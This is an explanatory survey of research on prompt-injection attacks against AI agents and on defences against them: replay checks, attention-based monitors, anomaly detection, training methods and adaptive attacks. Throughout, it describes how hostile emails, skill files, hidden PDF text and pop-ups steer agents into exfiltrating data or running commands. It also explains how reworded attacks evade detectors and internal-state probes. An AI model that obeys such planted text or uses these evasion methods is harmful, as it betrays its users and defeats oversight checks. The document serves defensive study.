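Suppose a user asks the office assistant when the printing firm needs some artwork. The assistant searches the mailbox, and one of the emails it finds contains an instruction to send the company's client list to an outside address. The user never mentioned sending a file, but the model produces a call to send the list.

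Before running the call, the harness gives the model the same emails again, but replaces the user's question and the assistant's earlier actions with a neutral request to summarise the content and carry out any instructions in it. The model again produces a call to send the client list to the outside address. The harness turns each call into a short description and uses an embedding model to convert the descriptions into vectors. It calculates the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which is close to 1 when the descriptions mean nearly the same thing. If the similarity is above 0.8, the harness stops the run before the file is sent.

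The outcome depends on both runs, as these variations show:

| Situation | Call in the original run | Call in the second run | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant obeys the hostile email | Send list to outsider | Send list to outsider | Stopped |
| The assistant ignores the hostile email and answers the question | None | Send list to outsider | Continues |
| The user asks for the list to go to the accountant, and no email contains an instruction | Send list to accountant | None | Continues |
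| The user tells the assistant to do whatever the email asks | Send list to outsider | Send list to outsider | Stopped |

In the second situation, the harness stores the suspicious call, so it will still find the match if the assistant answers the question first and tries to send the file three steps later. The harness compares only the tool calls because the text around them can differ between runs even when the action is the same. When Zhu and colleagues compared the model's whole output instead, the success rate of AgentDojo's strongest standard attack rose from about 1% to 17%.

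Averaged over four kinds of attack on a GPT-4o agent in AgentDojo, MELON cut the attack success rate from 16% to 0.24%. But it also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed when there was no attack from 80% to 68%. Also repeating the user's request after the tool results raised this share to 76%, with an attack success rate of 0.32%. The second run roughly doubles the cost of model calls but adds little delay, because the two runs can happen in parallel.

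MELON raised false alarms on nine of the 97 harmless tasks. In all nine, as in the last row of the table, the user told the agent to follow instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a website. Zhu and colleagues argue that these are real security risks, since anyone who can edit the list can control the agent. Their argument is reasonable, but a user who wants the to-do list done still can't get the agent to do it.

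The researchers also examined 66 attacks that MELON missed across three models. In 73% of them, the attacker only wanted to change the agent's reply, for example to recommend an expensive purchase, so there was no tool call to compare. In another 15%, the original run already had some of the information the attacker wanted and skipped a call that the second run made. The remaining misses involved invented information or calls to tools that didn't exist.

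MELON would also have trouble with a forged invoice when the user has asked the assistant to pay. If the invoice lists only an amount and an account number, the model has no reason to pay it under the neutral request, so the calls from the two runs won't match and the payment will go through. If the invoice asks for payment within 30 days, the second run might also produce a payment, but then a genuine invoice with the same request would also trigger an alarm.

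Zhu and colleagues give a mathematical guarantee for an extended version that averages the results of *n* second runs, each with a different neutral request. If the average similarity is 0.3 for harmless actions and 0.7 for hostile ones, and the threshold is 0.5, the chance of an error is at most exp(−2*n* × 0.2²), or about 0.03% for 100 runs. But the guarantee holds only if the runs make independent errors, which is doubtful when the same model reads the same document each time. Doing 100 extra runs per step would also take a lot of compute.

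*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) changes the documents instead of the user's request. The harness replays the step with versions of the tool results that keep the facts but weaken anything that works as a command, then checks whether the assistant still proposes the call. The question about the artwork gives the assistant no reason to send a client list, so the transfer should disappear in the replay and the harness would block it. If the user had asked for the transfer, it should still appear.

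AttriGuard stopped every attack in static tests with four models and two benchmarks. It used about twice as many tokens as an undefended agent and reduced utility by about 3%. Its stated scope excludes attacks that only change the agent's text, and tasks where the user lets an untrusted file decide what to do. *AgentSentry* (2026) combines the two approaches. It uses up to four kinds of replay, with the user's request present or masked and the tool results original or cleaned.

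### Finding the passage that drove an action

An agent may have read hundreds of pages before it proposes an action, and a detector that checks all of them can miss one planted sentence. *AgentWatcher* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) first finds the passages that most influenced the action, then has a second model judge only those.

The software finds the passages using attention weights, which indicate how much a model draws on each earlier token when it processes a new one. An open model reads the user's task, everything the agent has retrieved, and the proposed action. The software averages the attention from the action to each retrieved token over all the model's layers and attention heads. It then slides a ten-token window along the text to find where the average is highest. It keeps that window, the 150 tokens before it and the 50 after it, to reduce the chance of cutting an instruction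 in half. It repeats this for two more windows that don't overlap, which leaves at most 630 tokens to check.

A small monitor model then reads these passages with a summary of the user's task, the proposed action and a list of written rules. For example, a request to do something beyond the user's task counts as an injection unless it is necessary for the task or comes from a source the user named. The monitor gives a brief reason and a verdict, and quotes any injection it finds. A developer can therefore see why it raised an alarm and edit the rules, which isn't possible with a probe's score.

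On a sample of 200 AgentDojo cases, AgentWatcher cut the attack success rate from 22% to 1% or less, while utility fell from 73% to 71%. Wang and colleagues also tested it on six datasets of long documents and code, where attacks succeeded 11% to 89% of the time without a defence and at most 6% of the time with AgentWatcher. PromptArmor barely helped on long government reports, where it reduced one attack's success rate from 86% to 85%.

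Finding the right passages seems to account for only a small part of this improvement. When Wang and colleagues skipped that step, the highest attack success rate on the long documents was still only 10%, and the AgentDojo results hardly changed. Most of the improvement apparently comes from the monitor and its rules, and selecting passages mainly gives the monitor less text to read.

Unlike MELON, AgentWatcher can check a written answer as well as a tool call. But each check takes about eight seconds, so Wang and colleagues recommend using it only for risky actions such as running shell commands or opening stored passwords.

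The rules can also be hard to apply. In one test, the user wanted a pencil set, and the mailbox contained a harmless email from Alice, who asked for a replacement light bulb and gave her account name and password so that the user could pay from her account. The monitor flagged the email because it contained a request for an unrelated purchase with somebody else's login. A careful human assistant might have done the same, since the email doesn't show whether Alice can be trusted.

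The exemptions, however, can let attacks through. If the user tells the assistant to pay the printing firm's invoice, a forged invoice that appears to come from the firm contains the kind of instruction the rules allow.

### Comparing a whole run with normal work

A run can go wrong even when each step looks reasonable. For example, an agent might read a confidential file, summarise it for a second agent, and have that agent post the summary on a public page. *SKYNET* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that learns what normal runs look like and flags runs that differ too much from them. It trains only on harmless runs, so nobody has to collect examples of attacks.

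Skynet turns the log of a run into a graph. Each step is a node, labelled with the agent's role, the type of action, the tool and whether the step succeeded. The links between nodes show which step came first, which agent delegated work to which, and where data went. Two neural networks convert the graph into a vector, one using the labels and the other using the pattern of links.

To train the networks, the software makes altered copies of each harmless run. Some changes are harmless, such as swapping two steps that don't depend on each other. Others break one normal pattern of work, such as by giving an agent a job outside its role, taking data from an unusual source, removing a handover or extending a loop of retries. Training moves the harmless copies close to the original run in the vector space and the broken ones further away.

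The software then groups the harmless runs into 150 clusters, because normal work takes many forms. A new run's score is the squared distance from its vector to the nearest cluster centre. Skynet flags the run if the score exceeds a threshold, which Zhang and colleagues set so that under 1% of harmless runs would cross it. In a separate experiment, replacing the clusters with a single centre cut recall from 95% to 66%.

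In the main test, Skynet caught 722 of 808 abnormal runs (89%) and flagged five of 562 harmless ones (0.89%). It makes no extra language model calls. On average, scoring took 0.08 seconds for a finished run and about 0.1 seconds or less for an unfinished run after a new step. Checking after each step gives the harness a chance to stop a run before it does damage, rather than only report the damage at the end.

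The abnormal runs included 200 failures with no attacker, such as inefficient plans, impossible actions and agents that misjudged their own progress. Skynet caught all of them, as well as all 111 runs from a benchmark of unsafe agent behaviour. But these may have been easy cases, because a competing graph detector called Guardian also caught every one and raised fewer false alarms. On ATBench, a broader collection of 497 abnormal runs, Skynet's recall fell to 83% and Guardian's to 18%.

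Skynet's weakest category on ATBench was indirect prompt injection, where it caught 57 of 77 runs (74%). Zhang and colleagues explain that these runs look the most like normal ones. For example, the office assistant would search the mailbox, open an invoice and make a payment whether the invoice was genuine or forged, so the two graphs could be identical. The researchers recommend adding a detector that reads the content.

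The test data may also make Skynet look better than it is. All the harmless runs came from three simulated environments for household tasks, science experiments and online shopping, while the abnormal runs came from other benchmarks, only one of which shared some of those environments. Skynet could have got some of its results by detecting unfamiliar tasks or tools rather than harm. Kale and Vishwanath found a similar shortcut in probes by comparing attacks with clean runs of the same tasks. Zhang and colleagues didn't include that comparison, so the 0.89% false positive rate is weak evidence of how often Skynet would flag harmless runs after a company gives its agents a new tool and their normal work changes.

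## Whether the agent itself recognises a planted instruction

Developers also train the agent's model to ignore instructions in the documents it reads, which would make the agent less dependent on separate detectors. In their tests, recent models follow few planted instructions. But a model can fail to carry out a planted instruction without detecting that anything is wrong with it, so nobody gets a warning.

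### Teaching a model whose instructions count

In 2024, OpenAI researchers proposed training models to follow an instruction hierarchy. The developer's instructions rank highest, then the user's, then text from tools, such as web pages and emails. Suppose the user asks the office assistant to summarise an email, and the email tells it to forward the client list. The training example pairs this input with the summary the model would have written if the email hadn't contained the instruction. Other examples train the model to follow harmless lower-ranked instructions, such as a user's request to reply in Spanish. Without these examples, the model might learn to ignore everyone but the developer.

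StruQ, a method from the same year, puts the instruction and the data in separate parts of the input, divided by reserved markers. The harness deletes any copies of these markers from incoming text so that an attacker can't forge them. StruQ also trains the model on examples with extra instructions planted in the data, where the correct answer responds only to the real instruction.

SecAlign, StruQ's successor, shows the model two answers to each contaminated input, one responding to the user's instruction and the other to the planted one. It trains the model to make the first answer more likely and the second less likely than they were in the original model. Meta SecAlign applies this method to larger open models and puts untrusted text in its own labelled part of the input. Adaptive attackers have since beaten both StruQ and Meta SecAlign.

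Both methods target models that answer straight away. A reasoning model first writes a long chain of thought, so training it on complete outputs can add hundreds or thousands of tokens to every example. In *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026) train the model's hidden states instead.

They start with two versions of a prompt, one clean and one with a planted instruction. Both versions end with the same few tokens, typically about six, which close the user's turn and open the model's reply. A frozen copy of the original model reads the clean prompt, and the software saves its hidden states at those tokens. The model in training reads the contaminated prompt. Its loss is the sum, over every layer and each shared token, of

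‖*h*(contaminated prompt) − *h*₀(clean prompt)‖²

where *h* is the hidden state of the model in training and *h*₀ that of the frozen copy. The loss is zero if the model, just before it replies, is in the same state as it would have been without the attack. A second term applies the same penalty to harmless prompts so that the model's ordinary behaviour doesn't drift. The whole procedure needs only 500 contaminated prompts, 500 harmless ones and no written answers.

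Shah and colleagues compared activation training with output training, which uses the same pairs but teaches the model to reproduce the original model's full answer to the clean prompt. In static tests, both methods cut the attack success rate to nearly zero on three of five reasoning models. On a fourth, GPT-OSS-20B, 4.4% of attacks in one benchmark succeeded after output training, compared with 29.6% after activation training.

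The ranking of the two methods reversed when the researchers used reinforcement learning to train a separate attacker against each defended model. On GPT-OSS-20B, the attacker succeeded 57.4% of the time against output training and 37.0% against activation training. It succeeded nearly 100% of the time against undefended models. Neither method was robust on a small Gemma 4 model. On Phi-4-reasoning, output training was more robust but made the model worse at its ordinary tasks. All of these prompt-injection tests used single exchanges without tools, so they are weak evidence of how an agent would behave many steps into a task.

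StruQ, SecAlign and activation consistency training all reward the model for answering as if the planted instruction weren't there, but not for telling the user about the attack. An office assistant trained this way might summarise a hostile email correctly without telling its user that somebody had tried to steal the client list. Activation consistency training could also interfere with probes that read the agent's hidden states, because it trains the model to make its states after an attack resemble those after a clean document.

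### Why attacks on coding agents fail

A skill is a folder of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a particular kind of work. Programmers download skills from public registries. *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey that checked 98,380 public skills and confirmed 157 as malicious.

Yang and colleagues took 471 shell commands from a library that security teams use to imitate real intrusions. Six language models each wrote a harmless-sounding description of every command. This produced 2,826 skill files, each presenting its command as a required setup step. The researchers put each file in a code repository and asked two agents, Gemini CLI and Qwen Code, to build a simple web app. The agents could run any command without approval. Gemini CLI complied with the malicious instruction in about 96% of runs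 and Qwen Code in about 74%.

The remaining runs are more informative about recognition. Yang and colleagues sorted them by what the agent did:

| What the agent did | Gemini CLI | Qwen Code |
|---|---|---|
| Called the step unsafe and declined it | 17 (15%) | 95 (13%) |
| Declined it as irrelevant to the task | 0 | 74 (10%) |
| Mentioned it, but neither agreed nor declined | 50 (45%) | 186 (25%) |
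| Never mentioned it | 44 (40%) | 377 (52%) |
| All failed attacks | 111 | 732 |

The agents explicitly refused on safety grounds in only 112 of 5,629 runs, or 1.99%. In half of the failed attacks, the agent never mentioned the hostile setup step. Such an oversight protects the user only by luck, since an agent that misses a hostile step will presumably miss a genuine one too. A later version that follows project instructions more carefully could be easier to attack, much as the stronger models were in AgentDojo's early tests.

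Some refusals did show that the agent understood the threat. In one run, Qwen Code read the script behind the setup step, saw that it would plant code to read a sensitive system file, and built the web app without running the script. Given the same skill, Gemini CLI said it would run the command because the project's guidelines required it.

An agent can also decline a step because it doesn't help with the user's task, without having to work out whether anyone is hostile. In one case, Qwen Code skipped a step about system timers because a simple web app didn't need any. This may partly explain why Qwen Code followed only 38.5% of the commands for sending data out, compared with 95.5% for Gemini CLI. Checking for relevance would be much less useful against a hostile command that resembled normal setup work.

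The high success rates need careful reading because Yang and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the agent declared that it would run the command. They confirmed that a command ran in only one case, which they attribute mainly to their 120-second time limit and restrictive sandbox. The three small language models used to judge the runs also disagreed widely about Qwen Code. One gave a success rate of 22% and another 95%, because the agent often mentioned the step and then moved on without committing to it. Human labelling of a sample gave an estimate of 71%, close to the rate based on the judges' majority verdict.

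The 1.99% figure may understate how often agents recognise a planted instruction, because the researchers looked for refusals only among failed attacks. An agent that voiced a suspicion and then agreed to run the command anyway would count as exploited. Skills are also an unusually hard case because, unlike web pages, they are meant to give agents instructions, and the user had told the agent to review the available skills before starting. Ranking instructions by source doesn't help much when the user has installed the hostile skill.

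### Noticing the attack and acting anyway

An agent that recognises something odd may still act on it. *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026) describes a small experiment with an algebra quiz. The printed page had five questions and an optional challenge. A second version of the PDF looked identical but had extra text that only software could read. The extra text included a sixth algebra problem, a request for the AI to identify itself, a request involving a cryptographic signature, and an instruction borrowed from *The Shining*.

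Howard gave each version to two assistants, Claude and Codex, and asked for a complete worked answer sheet. Both answered only what was on the page when given the ordinary quiz. When given the altered one, they also solved the sixth problem and noted that it wasn't part of the visible quiz. Codex wrote that it treated notes addressed to an AI as content rather than instructions. Neither assistant visibly complied with the other hidden requests.

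The test ran each assistant only once per version, so it can't give a failure rate. It's also debatable whether the assistants did anything wrong. The user had asked for a complete answer sheet, and a teacher who read the notes would have learned that the file contained hidden text. But the assistants let a document add to their work after noticing that the addition was hidden. If the printing firm's invoice had an invisible extra charge, and an assistant paid it and mentioned this in a footnote, the user would find out only after the money had been sent.

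The assistants apparently rejected hidden text that looked like an order to an AI and accepted hidden text that looked like part of the assignment. Cao, Lim and colleagues found a similar pattern on a larger scale in *VPI-Bench* (2025). They built 306 tests around copies of Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, Messenger and an email client, with hostile instructions in pop-ups, chat messages and emails. The instructions were visible on the screen, and a person would usually have spotted them, but the user had left the agent to work alone. The agent was more likely to adopt the attacker's task the more closely it related to the user's.

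VPI-Bench records separately whether an agent attempted the attacker's task and whether it completed the task. If a pop-up tells an agent to upload a file of bank details, and the agent searches for the file but can't find it, the attack has failed even though the agent didn't resist it. Agents sometimes completed only part of a hostile task, which can still do damage if that part was reading a private file.

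On some of the sites, attacks deceived agents up to 51% of the time when the agents controlled a whole computer, and up to 100% of the time when they were confined to a browser. Cao and colleagues also found that the agents often didn't recognise the attacks, especially in email. Warnings in the developer's standing instructions were largely ineffective. These agents date from 2025, and newer ones do much better on their developers' own tests.

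### What developers report

Developers publish prompt-injection results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. These results mostly count successful attacks, so they don't measure whether a model recognised the attacks it didn't obey. A robustness score of 99% could include many cases where the model overlooked the hostile step, as the coding agents did.

The table collects figures from 2026 system cards. VentureBeat, The Decoder and Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) reported the Claude figures. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) and Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026) reported the OpenAI figures. All these models are slightly older than Anthropic's Fable 5.2.

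| Model | Test | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, February 2026 | One attempt, safeguards off | 17.8% |
| Claude, February 2026 | Up to 200 attempts, safeguards off | 78.6% |
| Claude, February 2026 | Up to 200 attempts, safeguards on | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser agent, per attempt, safeguards off | 31.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser agent, per attempt, safeguards on | 0.5% |
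| Claude Opus 5 | Browser agent, 129 scenarios | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan benchmark, 15 attempts | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark, 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attacker, 200 attempts per scenario | 2.09% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding, adaptive attacker, 200 attempts per scenario | 0.41% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Indirect injection, average | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Sol | Indirect injection | 2.87% |

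An attack is much more likely to succeed when the attacker can keep trying, as someone who can email the office assistant every day can. In the first three rows, which VentureBeat took from Anthropic's February card, one model's failure rate more than quadruples with repeated attempts. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, at least one of 200 attempts would succeed about 63% of the time. The actual figure would probably be lower, because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others and so real attempts aren't independent.

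Anthropic's safeguards cut Opus 4.8's failure rate against planted instructions in a browser from 31.5% to 0.5%, so most of the protection came from the safeguards rather than the model's own judgement. A company that runs the same model in its own harness may not get the lower figure. The models have also improved. Without safeguards, the earlier Sonnet 4.6 failed on 50.7% of browser attempts, while Mythos Preview, which wasn't on general sale, failed on 5.9%.

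VentureBeat also reports that, with safeguards on, turning off the model's reasoning took Opus 4.8 from 0.5% to zero across all 129 browser scenarios. The difference is small, but it's a reason not to assume that more reasoning makes a model safer. Shah and colleagues cite earlier research in which reasoning models recognised that a request was harmful and then reasoned their way into complying.

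Opus 5's 0% in a browser is the most impressive figure in the table, but no successful attacks in 129 scenarios is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. That bound assumes an attacker's next scenario would resemble the ones Anthropic tested. The same model failed 2.0% of the time on a benchmark from Gray Swan, an outside security firm.

A model can also improve on one test and get worse on another. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result at the time on an external benchmark from Gray Swan and was broadly comparable to its predecessors at resisting malicious attacks on agents. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* concluded that Mythos 5 and its safeguards were less effective at blocking prompt injection, and that the card disclosed this inconspicuously under a reassuring headline. It also found similar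 regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5.

OpenAI's figures show that attacks planted in documents are much harder for models to resist than attacks from users. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks that OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red, sent through the chat, but on 3.77% of indirect attacks. Terra and Luna, two other models in the family, failed on 3.32% and 2.94% of indirect attacks. GPT-6 Sol's robustness score of 97.13% implies a failure rate of 2.87%, though it may come from a different test. OpenAI describes the larger GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol.

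The evidence on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon comes from PromptArmor, a company that sells protection against such attacks and shares its name with Shi and colleagues' scanner. Its benchmark, *FrontierBreach*, consists of long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending trades. PromptArmor describes it as the only known benchmark with any successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon. If so, the model resists the attacks in standard tests very well, but one buried in a long, realistic task can still succeed.

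An attack's success may depend more on who wrote it than on which model receives it. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the kind of deception that works on people, more than simple commands to override instructions. OpenAI compared attackers against the older GPT-5.1 on a set of indirect-injection scenarios. Human testers found a working attack in 13% of the scenarios, and GPT-Red found one in 84%.

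## How detectors hold up when the attacker adapts

Most of the detection rates in the earlier sections come from static tests, which use a fixed set of attacks. A real attacker who wants to divert the printing firm's payment can find out or guess which detector the office assistant uses, then rewrite the email until it gets through. Researchers who adapted their attacks in this way have usually beaten detectors that looked nearly perfect in static tests.

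### What a static test leaves out

Suppose a detector catches 95% of the attacks in a benchmark. An attacker with a copy of the detector can test a hundred wordings in private and email the user only one that the detector misses. The 95% doesn't measure how well the detector would work against this attacker, because it is an average that includes many wordings the attacker would never send.

Fixed attack sets also become outdated. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers often reuse published attacks that worked on earlier models, and that some also train their defences on similar examples. *AutoPI* (2026) describes the result of such a test as robustness to a "frozen distribution" of attacks. Static tests are still common because they need few resources and are easy to repeat. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detectors, states that its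 attacker gets no feedback and doesn't adapt. That is a reasonable way to compare detectors, but it can't predict how well one will do against a determined attacker.

An adaptive evaluation has to start with a threat model, which sets out what the attacker knows and can observe. The attacker's access can range from seeing only the model's final output to inspecting its weights and internal states. Nasr and colleagues follow the usual rule in computer security, that a defence should hold even if the attacker knows how it works. *AutoDojo* (2026) assumes a weaker attacker, who knows the general kinds of defence but not which one the agent uses. This attacker's planted text also has to work on agents doing different tasks for different users.

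The word "adaptive" is ambiguous. According to *PIPETTE* (2026), machine learning researchers use it for an attacker who knows the defence, while security researchers use it for one who refines the attack through repeated attempts. A defence that withstands one kind of attacker could still fail against the other.

The attacker also needs useful feedback and a large enough budget. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a way to train agents to resist planted instructions, describes an automated attacker that got no signal it could learn from. The paper warns that such a failed run "is not evidence of adaptive robustness" and claims protection only against static attacks. *AutoPI* reports the attack success rate as a function of budget, which helps show whether a defence stops attacks or only raises the budget they need. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence shouldn't count as secure if a cluster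 of ordinary GPUs can break it in a day. They also recommend human testers, who often find attacks that automated searches miss. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) sets out a similar protocol for structural defences.

### Twelve defences against four kinds of attack

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, many of whom work at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, published tests of 12 defences. Some target jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get harmful content out of the model, and the others target prompt injection. For each defence, the researchers picked the attacks they thought most likely to work from four families: gradient methods, which use the model's internal calculations; reinforcement learning; a search that repeatedly varies and selects candidate texts; and human testers. More than 500 people took part in an online competition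 to break the defences.

The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences, although most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero. The table shows results for the prompt injection defences that have a single attack success rate.

| Defence | Approach | Adaptive attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the untrusted text | Over 95% |
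| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the document | Over 95% |
| StruQ | Trains the model | 100% |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Google's Model Armor | Detector | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | Detector | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the step a second time | 95% |

In static tests on AgentDojo, as few as 1% of attacks got past Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% got past Meta SecAlign. Researchers bypassed DataSentinel in every case, and the model then did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence.

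Keeping a defence secret doesn't help much either. An attacker who knew how MELON worked succeeded 95% of the time, but a search that didn't use that knowledge still succeeded 76% of the time.

The rates aren't comparable between defences, because Nasr and colleagues mostly tested each defence on the benchmarks from its own paper. The search against the detectors received the detector's confidence score after each attempt. A stranger emailing the office assistant wouldn't normally see that score, but could get it by running a private copy of the detector if it is openly available, as PromptGuard is.

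On a selected subset of scenarios and defences, the human testers collectively succeeded every time, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time. The human result pools many people's attempts, so it doesn't show that a typical person would beat the search. Automated attackers have probably improved since then. In OpenAI's later comparison, GPT-Red found working attacks in far more scenarios than human testers did.

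Nasr and colleagues found that combining several detectors didn't solve the problem. They still consider detectors worth using as part of a defence, because detectors are easy to deploy and block some unsophisticated attacks. Most of the hostile pages in Google's web scan used unsophisticated attacks.

### Requests that look like ordinary work

Many of the texts that evaded the detectors weren't obviously harmful and contained no clear attempt to override the user's instructions. Some presented the attacker's task as routine company procedure.

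Suppose the office assistant reads an email asking for copies of all paid invoices to be sent to an outside auditor. The same email could be a normal request at one firm and an attempt to steal financial records at another, so a detector that reads only the email can't tell which it is. Flagging every email that describes a procedure would catch the attack, but it would also flag a great deal of harmless mail. To distinguish the two cases, the detector needs information about what the user wants and how the firm works.

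Making a request look innocent also makes it less likely to work. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports an experiment in which a language model reworded 91 planted instructions as ordinary document text, which pushed one released detector's miss rate close to 100%. But the original instructions had worked on the target model 38.5% of the time, while the versions chosen to evade PromptGuard worked 15.4% of the time and those chosen to evade Protect AI's detector 19.8%. The model was apparently less likely to follow the softer wording. An attacker who can send many emails may well accept the lower success rate.

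A scanner can use the user's request as evidence. In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) tested a "firewall" called the Sanitizer, a language model that reads each tool result alongside the user's task and rewrites the result to remove anything suspicious. In static tests on AgentDojo with a GPT-4o agent, it cut the attack success rate from 58% to zero. Utility without an attack fell from 83% to 74%.

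They then ran a harder test in three stages on AgentDojo's messaging tasks, moving to the next stage only if the attack failed. The first stage used an existing AgentDojo attack. The second used seven templates that made the planted request look like trustworthy background information. In the third, a language model that knew the defence revised the attack over ten rounds, with feedback in each round.

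PromptArmor let through 75.5% of the attacks (8% in the first stage, 64% in the second and 3.5% in the third). The Sanitizer let through 30% (none in the first stage, 12.5% in the second and 17.5% in the third). PromptArmor therefore failed mainly against fixed templates, before any automated adaptation began. Its earlier near-perfect scores seem to have depended on AgentDojo's standard attacks being easy to spot, and a better static test could have revealed much of the weakness.

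Bhagwatkar and colleagues think the Sanitizer did better because it writes a new version of the tool result, while PromptArmor has to find the planted passage and delete it. But the Sanitizer is their own defence, and ten rounds is a small number, so 30% is better read as a minimum than as an estimate of how often a determined attacker would succeed.

The same study found errors in benchmarks that make agents look more vulnerable than they are. Agent Security Bench added the attacker's tools to the set the agent had chosen and counted any use of them as a successful attack. When the researchers let the agent choose its own tools, the attack success rate fell from 74% to 9%. In some AgentDojo tasks, the planted text replaced information the agent needed, so it couldn't finish the task even if it ignored the attack. Correcting this and some overly strict scoring raised measured utility under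 attack from 61% to 72%.

### Web pages adapted to the defence

A detector that knows the user's task can still miss an attack if the web page hides the evidence. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) used 360 test pages built from screenshots of ten real websites. Each page had a pop-up that looked like an ordinary notice, such as a request to sign in or allow notifications. The pop-up's button led somewhere harmful, but the destination wasn't visible in a screenshot. An attack succeeded if the agent downloaded the attacker's file, typed into a fake login page or granted a permission before the defence raised an alarm.

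Half the pages were for agents that see only screenshots, and the other half for browser agents that also receive a list of the page's clickable elements. The researchers first tested each defence on the original pages. Then an automated attacker, with information about how the defence worked but no access to its weights, revised each page using up to ten rounds of feedback. The table shows some of the attack success rates.

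| Defence | Screenshot agent, fixed pages | Screenshot agent, adapted pages | Browser agent, fixed pages | Browser agent, adapted pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.0% | – | 89.3% | – |
| WARD-2B, a trained detector | 91.5% | 96.1% | 87.0% | 92.0% |
| SnapGuard | 24.3% | 78.3% | 15.9% | 80.6% |
| DeAction, which compares each action with the user's task | 60.9% | 88.3% | 70.4% | 74.1% |
| In-Context Defense, which shows the agent examples of safe reasoning | 36.9% | 69.8% | 90.9% | 95.2% |

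Adapted attacks succeeded on average 91.87% of the time against 10 defences for screenshot agents, and 91.99% of the time against 11 defences for browser agents. These averages are weak evidence of the effect of adaptation, because most of the defences had already failed on the fixed pages. Several of those defences had stopped nearly all the pop-ups in VPI-Bench, which state the hostile task openly, so changing the style of attack was enough to defeat them.

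Adapting the attack made the most difference against defences that had done well at first, above all SnapGuard. SnapGuard's early success was partly luck. Nearly all its alarms came from its check for unusually smooth images, and plain borders in the browser agent's screenshots had pushed most of the pages below that check's threshold.

The agent in these tests ran on Qwen3-VL-8B, a small model, and a stronger one might have resisted more of the pop-ups. The attacker also got unusually detailed feedback, including SnapGuard's own measurements. But the adapted pages worked on two other models without further changes, with average success rates between 84% and 95%, so an attacker may be able to prepare a page on one agent and use it against another.

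Retraining a detector on the new attacks can make it flag harmless content. After Zhang and colleagues trained WARD-2B on their attack pages, the attack success rate fell to zero. But when they replaced the hostile pop-ups with legitimate notices, the detector's false positive rate rose from 1.1% to 38.9% for the screenshot agent and 76.7% for the browser agent. It had apparently learned to flag pop-ups in general. DeAction, which instead compares actions with the user's task, raised false alarms in 43 of 60 harmless browser runs.

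### Whether internal signals are harder to evade

A planted instruction can only do harm by influencing the model, so a detector that reads the model's hidden states might be harder to fool than one that reads only the text. *Get my drift?* (2024) introduced probes that look for changes in these states after the model reads a document, and described this approach as more robust than marking untrusted text.

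Zou and colleagues tested PIShield against an attacker with full access to the model and the probe. The attacker optimised each planted instruction to look clean to the probe while still making the model obey. PIShield missed at most 2% of these attacks on each of four benchmarks. The researchers suggest that the attacker's two goals "may be inherently contradictory", because changes that make the model more likely to obey also make the instruction easier to detect.

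This is weak evidence for such a broad claim. The test used 100 examples per benchmark and 100 rounds of optimisation, with a type of gradient method that Nasr and colleagues consider unreliable. The attack may have failed because the search was poor.

*Bypassing Prompt Injection Detectors through Evasive Injections* (Jahed and Alouani, 2026) attacked the kind of probe introduced in *Get my drift?*. The attack evaded all five probes at once in 93.91% of cases on Phi-3 and 99.63% on Llama 3. These figures measure only evasion, not whether the planted instructions still worked. In a preliminary check of that, Llama 3 behaved much as before and obeyed some of the instructions. Phi-3 mostly ignored the user's request and produced irrelevant text, which gives some support to the idea that evading detection conflicts with controlling the model.

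They also retrained the probes for Phi-3, which then caught about 80–100% of new evasive attacks. As with WARD-2B, retraining also increased false alarms. When the five probes decided by majority vote, the share of clean prompts wrongly flagged rose from about 6% before retraining to 15% after.

*Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence against the claim. With the false positive rate held at 5%, an adaptive attacker with access to the model's internals cut the probe's recall from 100% to 47.5%, and the model still obeyed the attacks. A text classifier's recall fell only from 62.5% to 60%, so it caught more of the adaptive attacks than the probe did. The result shows that an attacker can sometimes evade a probe and still get the model to obey, though this probe isn't PIShield.

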